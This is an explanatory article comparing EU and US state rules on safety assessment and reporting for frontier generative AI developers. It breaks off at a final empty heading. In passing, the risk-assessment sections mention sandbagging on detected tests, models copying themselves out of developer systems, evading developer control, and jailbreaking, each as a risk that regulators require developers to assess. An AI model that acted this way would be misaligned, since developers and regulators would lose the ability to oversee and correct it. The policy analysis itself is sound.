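# Safety standards and reporting requirements for generative AI developers, compared across jurisdictions

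## What are these rules, and what do they ask of a developer?

Safety and reporting rules for generative AI are the laws, official codes and company pledges that govern how firms handle the dangers of the large AI models they train. Firms are expected to look for those dangers, record what they find, report to a public authority when something goes wrong, and let outsiders check the work. China's rules on generative AI services took effect in August 2023, the European Union's rules for developers in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. Rules in New York and Illinois follow in January 2027. Elsewhere, developers mostly set their own rules. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey with contributions from more than 100 experts, found that most risk management was still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun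 to write parts of it into law.

### Models, compute, and who counts as a developer

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from a very large set of examples and produces new text, images, sound, video or computer code. The EU and the US states mostly regulate a related category, the general-purpose AI model. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, published online by the European Commission, defines such a model as one that shows "significant generality", performs many distinct tasks competently, and can go into many different products. Almost every large generative model fits that description, but the two categories don't match exactly. A voice generator that only reads out train announcements is generative but not general-purpose, while Bengio and colleagues count some protein-structure predictors as general-purpose because researchers can adapt them to several kinds of biological problem.

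A model is also different from the product, or system, built with it. In the same report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI assembled from several models, a chat window, web access and other parts. Most of developers' duties apply to the model. Rules on labelling AI-generated content, or on using AI in sensitive work such as hiring, apply to the system. The EU has set different timetables for the model rules and the system rules.

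Legislators wanted to identify the most powerful models before anyone had tested them, so they used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU presumes that a model belongs in its strictest class above 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), and the US state laws start at 10^26. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would reach 10^25 in about twelve days and 10^26 in just under four months.

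The developer is the company that trains and releases a model. EU law uses the slightly wider term "provider", which also covers a firm that has somebody else develop a model and then releases it under its own name, even free of charge. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. If a software firm builds a customer-service chatbot on an OpenAI model and an insurer uses it, OpenAI is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system (a "downstream provider"), and the insurer is the deployer. The term "deployer" can confuse readers because engineers often use "deploy" to mean releasing a model, which the developer does.

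### The four duties

A developer's first step is to assess risk. In the EU, *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers of the most capable models to test them, including by deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms specific to models of that class. According to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks.

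The second duty is to document. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep a technical file for the authorities, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements unless their models carry systemic risk. Under the state laws, a large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a transparency report summarizing its risk assessments and their results.

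Developers must also report incidents. In the EU, they report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. In the three US states, they report critical safety incidents to a state body. The definition of an incident and the reporting deadline vary by law.

Outside checks are the least settled of the four. From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. METR points out that this auditor checks whether the company followed the required procedures, but doesn't have to judge whether its models are safe. Signatories to the EU Code of Practice are expected to bring in independent evaluators for new frontier models, unless the models are no riskier than ones already assessed. California requires developers to disclose how much outsiders took part in their assessments, but doesn't require them to involve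 any.

### Statute, code, standard, promise

These duties carry four degrees of legal force. A statute binds everyone it covers, and an authority or a court can punish a breach. Companies can choose to sign an official code, which a public body accepts as one way to show compliance with a statute. A technical standard is a detailed specification from a standards body. Following it is optional, though a statute can give legal advantages to companies that do. A voluntary commitment is a company's own promise. No AI regulator can fine a company merely for dropping one, although a promise that misleads customers may break consumer law.

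The EU Code of Practice adds detail to the general requirements of the EU AI Act. Article 55 of the Act, for example, requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the most capable models and the machines they run on, but doesn't define "adequate". Under the Code, a signatory must state which kinds of attacker it will protect its models against. These must at least include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. The Code counts a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems as an insider. A company that has done all this can cite the Code when the AI Office asks how it satisfies Article 55.

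Independent experts drafted the Code, which came out on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for every developer of a general-purpose model, and the safety and security chapter is for the few whose models carry systemic risk. On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began, the Commission and the AI Board (a body of member-state representatives) found the Code adequate, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* records. The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed in full, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

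Developers can legally stay out of the Code. The Act's duties apply equally to Meta and Google, but a developer outside the Code has to show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the Commission's draft and final guidelines, reports that for signatories the Commission will focus on whether they keep to the Code, and may count adherence in their favour when it sets a fine. Other developers must report the measures they have taken and can expect more requests for information. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models said that for the first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

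Signing the Code does not give a developer a presumption of conformity, the strongest advantage EU law offers short of an exemption. Under that presumption, the authorities must assume that a company following a qualifying standard complies with the law unless they can prove otherwise. Only harmonised standards carry it. European bodies write these at the Commission's request, and the Commission then lists them in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, describes the codes in its preamble as having "limited legal effect". It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. A signatory could therefore, in principle, follow the Code in full and still be found not to meet the Act's requirements. The copyright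 chapter carries a similar caveat. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that following the chapter does not guarantee compliance with copyright law, which is ultimately for the courts to decide.

The Code is formally a stopgap that developers may rely on only until a harmonised standard exists, which could take a long time. The standards now in preparation cover high-risk AI systems, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on standardisation, and none deals with general-purpose models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to see how the Code worked first, which could leave companies without a standard until at least 2030. International standards don't automatically fill the gap either. The Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001, a widely known standard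 for managing AI within an organisation, did not match the Act's quality-management rules, and ordered a new one.

The US states, by contrast, have no official code. Their statutes require large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks, and a company that ignores its framework can be fined. This makes formerly voluntary commitments enforceable, though each company still decides most of the content of its framework.

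### How the rules came about

The documentation duty grew out of *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), in which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every trained model come with a short document. It would give the model's intended uses and its test results, broken down by groups such as age and sex where relevant. They included two small examples, for detectors of smiling faces and toxic comments. Developers took up the format for much larger models, and some of the resulting "system cards" run to hundreds of pages.

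Governments first asked large developers for promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, told the White House that they would test models inside and outside the company before release, protect them from theft, and report publicly on the models' capabilities and limits. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Companies followed through to a fair extent. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve that published or updated such a framework in 2025. The EU Code and the US state laws then adopted the idea of a safety framework almost unchanged.

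When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it was thinking mainly of AI systems with a fixed purpose, such as software that ranks job applicants. The first draft left out general-purpose models, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, and legislators added them as generative AI spread. The Act became law in June 2024 and entered into force that August. Its structure still reflects this history, with one set of duties for high-risk systems and a separate chapter for general-purpose models.

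California's legislature passed its own bill the same summer. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, and required them to be able to shut their models down and to undergo yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and took no account of where a model would be used. An expert group he convened recommended more transparency, and a year later he signed SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest models but requires far less of their developers. They must publish, report and protect whistleblowers, but the law does not forbid them from releasing a risky model. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern, though Illinois restores the yearly audit.

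### When each regime takes effect

The EU dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and its FAQ on general-purpose models, and the US state dates come from METR.

| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, chapter on general-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027 |
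| California | SB 53 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| China | Interim measures on generative AI services; labelling measures | 15 August 2023; 1 September 2025 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 |

In 2026, the AI Omnibus delayed only one part of the EU's AI Act, the duties on high-risk systems, because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not yet in place. Systems in sensitive fields such as hiring now have until 2 December 2027, sixteen months longer than the Act first allowed. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a year longer than first allowed.

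The duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates and have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed that the AI Office could enforce them from 2 August 2026. The rule requiring chatbots to tell people they are dealing with a machine took effect the same day. Generative systems must now also put machine-readable marks on their output, though the Omnibus gave systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply. A company that trains a general-purpose model and also sells a recruitment tool built on it must therefore meet its duties for the model now, while most of its duties for the tool are still a year away.

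## Which developers and models are covered?

The EU, California, New York and Illinois all start from the compute used to train a model. The EU bases coverage on the model, while the three states also consider the developer's revenue, so a company with a very large model and little revenue is exempt from most of the states' requirements.

### The EU's two lines

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do, without a numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add one. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. To set the threshold, the Commission looked at eight small models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which had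 taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

A model's capabilities can override the training compute threshold in either direction. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

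The EU's heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, whose capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The EU presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that the model will cross it. Companies reserve computing capacity long before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins. The Commission can therefore receive a notice well before there is a finished model to test.

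In the same notice, the developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the class. It has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores showing that the model performs worse than the leading models. The Commission won't remove a model from the class because of safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests, since it treats them as ways of managing the risk. The duties apply until the day the Commission informs the developer that it accepts the argument.

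The European Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Its criteria include capability tests, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three states regulate foundation models, roughly the same thing as general-purpose models, that were trained using more than 10^26 operations. This number matches the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, the 2023 federal order on AI, as the law firm McDermott notes in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

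A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, even if it never releases the model. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its owner.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) shows how the duties are divided. Comparing it with Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* shows that the California and New York laws are similar to it but not identical.

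| Duty | Who owes it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | All three states |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | All three states |
| Refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers | All frontier developers | California, Illinois |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large only | All three states |
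| Add summaries of risk assessments to the transparency report | Large only | All three states |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large only | All three states |
| File a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts, and pay a share of the regulator's costs | Large only | New York, Illinois |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large only | Illinois, from 2028 |

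Smaller frontier developers face less risk of penalties than readers might infer from the table. Illinois's civil penalties for failing to publish documents or report incidents apply only to large frontier developers, and according to Gluck, so do California's penalties.

New York added its revenue test late. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* reports that the legislature's version applied to developers spending more than $100 million a year on compute. A well-funded start-up with no customers could have met that test. Under the final law, it can train a frontier model without taking on the heavier duties until its revenue reaches the threshold.

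The exemptions also differ. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research, and California has no such exemption. Illinois's law doesn't mention universities, but it covers only "nongovernmental" organisations, so it wouldn't apply to a government laboratory.

New York's law also covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that this limit could help the law survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine restricting how far states can burden trade beyond their borders. California and Illinois have no such general requirement, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). But Illinois bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state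 without a current disclosure statement.

### Working out where a model falls

For large language models of the standard "dense" design, which use all their parameters on every piece of text, the European Commission offers a simple estimate:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to correct the model, which gives the 6.

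| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | EU | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | Below both lines | Outside |
| 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk | Outside |
| 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic risk | Inside |

The 7-billion-parameter model falls below every threshold, but another 400 billion training tokens would take it past the EU's, which is 10^23. The Commission also accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%, so the model's actual training compute could already be about 1.1 × 10^23. One of the eight models on which the EU threshold is based had only 600 million parameters but reached 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

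In the EU, a developer of the 200-billion-parameter model must notify the Commission, assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. The three states' laws impose no requirements on that developer, and would do so only if it used about five and a half times as much compute.

For the largest model, the state duties depend on the developer's revenue. If the developer had $2 billion of revenue last year, all the duties in the state table apply. If it had $40 million, it must publish the basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The same $40 million developer counts as large if a parent company with $3 billion of revenue controls it. Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a company that first passes $500 million during 2027 becomes a large frontier developer in 2028. Revenue doesn't change the model's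 class in the EU, although the Code of Practice allows simpler ways for small and medium-sized companies to comply.

A developer can instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For one image generator, the Commission used 200,000 chip-hours, a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second and an achieved rate of 50% of peak speed, which gives about 10^23 operations.

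For the 10^25 threshold, the developer must also count the computation used for fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and for generating any private synthetic data. If it generates 100 examples and keeps the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger model that its own model learned to imitate. Under the Illinois act, developers must also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but the act has no comparable list of exclusions.

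### Fine-tuned models

Most companies that adapt somebody else's model don't become its provider under EU law. Under the Commission's test, they do so only if the adaptation used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the 200-billion-parameter model above, that means more than 6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly enough to train it on another five trillion tokens. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, it uses a third of the relevant EU threshold instead. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large today.

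A company that passes the mark has to document only its own changes and new training data. If the original model carried systemic risk, however, the modified one does too, and the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties. When the original developer keeps training its own model, the EU treats the result as the same model, however many versions it releases.

The state laws have no one-third rule, and the Illinois act does not make clear whether it covers a company that fine-tunes someone else's model. A frontier model's computing total includes the original training run plus any changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On a broad reading, a company that lightly fine-tunes a downloaded model of 1.2 × 10^26 operations has produced a frontier model. But the act defines a frontier developer as someone who trains such a model "using computing power" above the threshold,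 which suggests that the company must have used that much itself. The narrower reading seems more natural, since the broad one would cover thousands of ordinary business users if a model of that size became freely available.

### Open weights

A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters. In the EU, releasing a model this way can qualify the developer for the open-source exemption, which means it doesn't have to keep a technical file, inform downstream companies or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The developer must still meet the copyright requirements and publish a summary of its training data, because people can't tell from the weights what data the model was trained on.

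To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and must publish its parameters and information about its architecture and use. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research, or if it requires companies with more than a certain number of users to sign a separate agreement, even though many people would call such a model open. Charging for access also rules out the exemption, but offering optional paid support does not. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can be exempt only if the Commission accepts that it poses no systemic risk.

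The three states have no equivalent exemption. Illinois defines deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification, so releasing a frontier model's weights triggers the transparency report requirement, as launching a paid service would.

### Foreign developers and models kept in-house

The EU's rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. If a foreign developer sells its model to a customer outside the EU who then builds it into a product sold in the EU, the developer is normally still responsible, unless its terms clearly exclude the EU. In that case, responsibility passes to the company that brought the product into the EU. The state laws also apply to developers based elsewhere. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, each of the three states'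 laws covers any developer whose models are accessible to users in that state, which would include every major frontier developer in the world.

The regimes differ more on models that are used only inside the company that developed them. The EU counts internal use as placing a model on the market only if the use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A bank that uses its own model to decide on loans would probably meet this test, but a laboratory that uses an unreleased model only for its own research might not. The Act's definition also expressly excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market.

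The states are stricter about developers' internal use of their models. A large frontier developer's safety framework must cover the risks of this use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, by default every three months.

### Is compute a good test?

Compute is known before a model exists. It also combines the model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, so regulators don't need to set a separate limit for each. However, the Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

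One complaint is that the EU's threshold covers too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code wrote in an accompanying statement that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that, by April 2026, tens of models were on course to do so within months. The states may face the same problem later. Crowell & Moring put the number of models above 10^26 at only a handful in mid-2026, but cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

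The opposite complaint is that capable models can fall below the compute threshold, which was part of Governor Newsom's objection to California's earlier bill. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of compute. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger model's answers and can gain much of its skill. The EU doesn't require the developer to count the compute that trained the larger model, so the distilled model can still fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

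Raising the threshold would address the first complaint but worsen the second, so the drafters also suggested a fast way for developers to contest the presumption, tests based on capability, and a public statement that the Commission would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models. In October 2025 the Commission's research arm published six reports, whose topics included safety benchmarks and a model's reach as possible criteria, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

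Capability benchmarks and user counts measure something closer to the actual danger than compute does, but benchmarks are available only after training and user counts only after release. Compute works better as a first filter, with capability tests used afterwards to exempt unremarkable models and cover dangerous small ones. The EU already has the legal powers for both steps but lacks a settled standard for using them.

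The European Commission could change the threshold fairly easily by delegated act, a form of secondary law that needs no new statute. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, also supported a revision and a way to rebut the presumption.

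An internal Commission note from early 2026 prioritised reviewing the compute threshold that year but set aside work on the other systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). These priorities favour developers who think the threshold covers too many models over critics who think it covers too few. In April the Commission had still not committed to an update, Bertuzzi found. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions before 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

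## What risks must a developer assess, and how?

The EU Code of Practice sets out a process for assessing models with systemic risk, and signatories must complete it before release. The US state laws list topics that a large developer's safety framework must cover but let the company design the process. Under both systems, the company decides how much risk is acceptable.

### Identifying the risks

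Under the European Commission's Safety and Security chapter, a company identifies the systemic risks its model could pose, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step. It must also repeat the process after release if something seriously weakens its case for the model's safety, such as a near miss or access to powerful new tools. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still holds.

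Between full assessments, the company runs lighter, often automated tests at "trigger points" that it chooses itself and justifies in its safety framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that companies can adapt, suggests testing at every doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for more efficient methods), after each later phase of training, and before staff give the model new tools or let new teams use it. A worrying result can lead to deeper tests or a full assessment.

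Every full assessment must cover four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, for instance because a model makes it much easier to design or obtain a weapon
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks that a model makes easier or more damaging
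- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do

The company must then look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, loss of privacy, concentration of power and harm to animal welfare. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products built on the model. A company could therefore reasonably leave out a harm that much weaker models cause just as easily.

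In this search, the company must consider the model's abilities, its tendencies, such as making up facts or resisting changes to its goals, and its circumstances, such as how many people use it and how closely anyone supervises it. For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could occur. Writing these scenarios is harder for manipulation than for a weapon, since persuasion is also part of ordinary advertising and politics. The Commission's taskforce of signatories discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios at its third meeting, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

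### Testing the model and estimating the risk

The analysis starts with information that doesn't depend on the particular model, such as research papers, records of past incidents and interviews with experts. The company uses this information to design tests. These can include question sets, practical tasks, deliberate attacks on the model, and "human uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers might find behaviour nobody predicted.

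The Code sets three standards for these tests. The results must be accurate within the test itself, which requires a large enough sample and a model that wasn't trained on the answers. The results must also be a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test, and other researchers must be able to reproduce them.

A model can look safer than it is if testers don't try hard enough to bring out its abilities. Companies must therefore use "elicitation", which means improving the model's performance with better prompts, tools, extra computing time or additional training. Their testers must be at least as skilled at this as the people likely to misuse the model. If those people could connect the model to professional hacking software, the testers should do so too. Companies must also reduce the chance of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly because it has detected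 a test.

Test teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the danger they are testing for. The Code suggests a relevant doctorate or three years of relevant work as evidence of this. Teams should have enough computing power and access to the model, including, where appropriate, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is a suitable testing period for most risks and methods.

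The company then traces the paths from the model to the harm and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be numerical, such as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, but the Code also allows a single word such as "moderate". Two companies could therefore follow the same steps and produce estimates that are not comparable.

### Deciding what is acceptable

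The company judges the results by comparing them with risk tiers in its own safety framework. A tier is a measurable level of danger, which the company defines mainly by what a model can do. For each of the four compulsory risks, the company must set tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For other risks, it can use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

METR's template includes a sample tier for cyber offence. A model reaches this tier when, after proper elicitation, it can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe this tier and that the template's safeguards for it may be insufficient.

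The framework must describe the safeguards that the company would need at each tier, and estimate when the company will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier reached so far. These forecasts give the company time to prepare. CADE reports that the taskforce considered combining companies' forecasts into a single forecast for the industry. A company must settle its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release.

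When the company applies its tiers, it must leave a safety margin for abilities that the tests missed, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that users might get around. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

If the risk is unacceptable, the company can't go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data, block certain requests, or restrict the model to vetted customers. Its safeguards have to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, such as "jailbreaking" (wording a request so that the model ignores its restrictions). The company then assesses the risk again.

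The framework must also name the people responsible. The Code separates four responsibilities, which are overseeing the risk process, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board that it is adequate. One arrangement the Code presumes to be sufficient puts a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, in charge of monitoring and bars them from also running research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on these roles because they most needed clarification, and gives companies a detailed checklist.

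### When a company needs an outside evaluator

The Code's requirement for independent outside testing has two exceptions. An evaluator is independent if it doesn't depend on the company financially or operationally and the company can't control its conclusions. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on how to apply the requirements.

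The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general ability and the specific danger, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no other known difference that would make it more dangerous. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could qualify, but a new flagship model that is clearly better at most tasks probably couldn't.

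A reference model is normally one that has been through the Code's full process. A model released before the Code came out in July 2025 can also qualify, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A company can therefore avoid outside testing by comparing its new model with an older one that nobody assessed under the Code. This should become less common as models improve, because fewer new models will score as low as those from early 2025.

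The second exception applies when a company searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still can't find a qualified evaluator. It can then go ahead, but must treat the missing outside test as an additional source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Outside testing continues after release. Unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer, the company must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can't normally delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

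### Protecting the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Under the Code, a signatory's "Security Goal" lists the attackers it will keep out. At a minimum, the list must include an outside team equivalent to about ten experienced professionals, with several months, up to €1 million and its own attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. It must also include any other attackers the company expects, and a more capable model is likely to attract stronger ones.

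The Code also says companies should encrypt the model's weights, keep a register of every copy, limit how many staff can access them, and run background checks on those staff. Companies should also isolate the model in a restricted computing environment so that it can't copy itself out. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose. The security duties don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because stealing it would gain an attacker little.

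### What the US state laws require

*California SB 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to manage "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of a few listed things. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

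| | EU Code | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Making attacks or accidents much easier or worse | Giving expert-level help to create or release a weapon |
| Cyberattacks | Enabling large-scale attacks, including by people who use the model | Attacks by the model without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | People can't reliably direct, change or shut down the model | The model evades the control of its developer or user |
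| Manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Not listed |
| Other crimes | No separate category | Murder, assault, extortion or theft by the model without meaningful human oversight |
| Further risks | The company must look for them | None |
| Minimum harm | No fixed number | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |

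The states' cyberattack category covers only attacks in which the model acts without human oversight. It probably doesn't cover a criminal gang that uses a model to find weaknesses in a power grid but directs each stage of the attack. The EU Code does cover that case. The states' definition also requires a "single incident", so a model that helped with ten thousand small frauds could cause $1 billion of losses without meeting it.

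The laws exclude some risks. They don't count information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, unless the only other source is another AI model of the same general kind. They also exclude the lawful activities of the federal government, and harm from the model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to that harm. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, adds that a fall in the value of shares isn't property damage.

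The three states give the same ten topics for a safety framework. A large developer must explain how it deals with:

- national and international standards and industry best practice
- thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- safeguards, based on the results of its assessments
- the review of assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
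- the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updates to the framework, and when a changed model needs new disclosures
- the security of unreleased weights
- critical safety incidents
- internal governance
- risks from its own use of its models

In California and Illinois, the developer must describe how it "approaches" these topics. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, interprets this wording as requiring a more detailed document (Kodama and Chen, 2026). All three laws require a review at least once a year, and if a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

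A framework can cover all ten topics without meeting anything like the Code's standards, because the state laws don't require a safety margin, a minimum level of elicitation or protection against any particular attacker. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the outside testing requirement in California and New York as "a self-described policy commitment". The yearly audit in Illinois checks compliance and doesn't fill this gap.

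### Models that the developer uses itself

A company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, often to write its own code or help with research. The state laws address this through the last item on the list and by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments, every three months by default. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule. New York requires the regulator to agree to the change, and the Illinois General Assembly also provided for the agency's agreement. The summaries stay confidential. The laws don't say how often a developer must carry out the assessments themselves.

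Under the EU Code, signatories must run lighter tests and monitor a model continuously throughout its development, and they can't keep using it in-house if they have judged the risk unacceptable. But the Code requires the full assessment, with outside evaluators, only before release or when circumstances change materially. A model could escape its developer's control before then, so the timing of the full assessment is important for this risk.

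### An example: a model that is better at hacking

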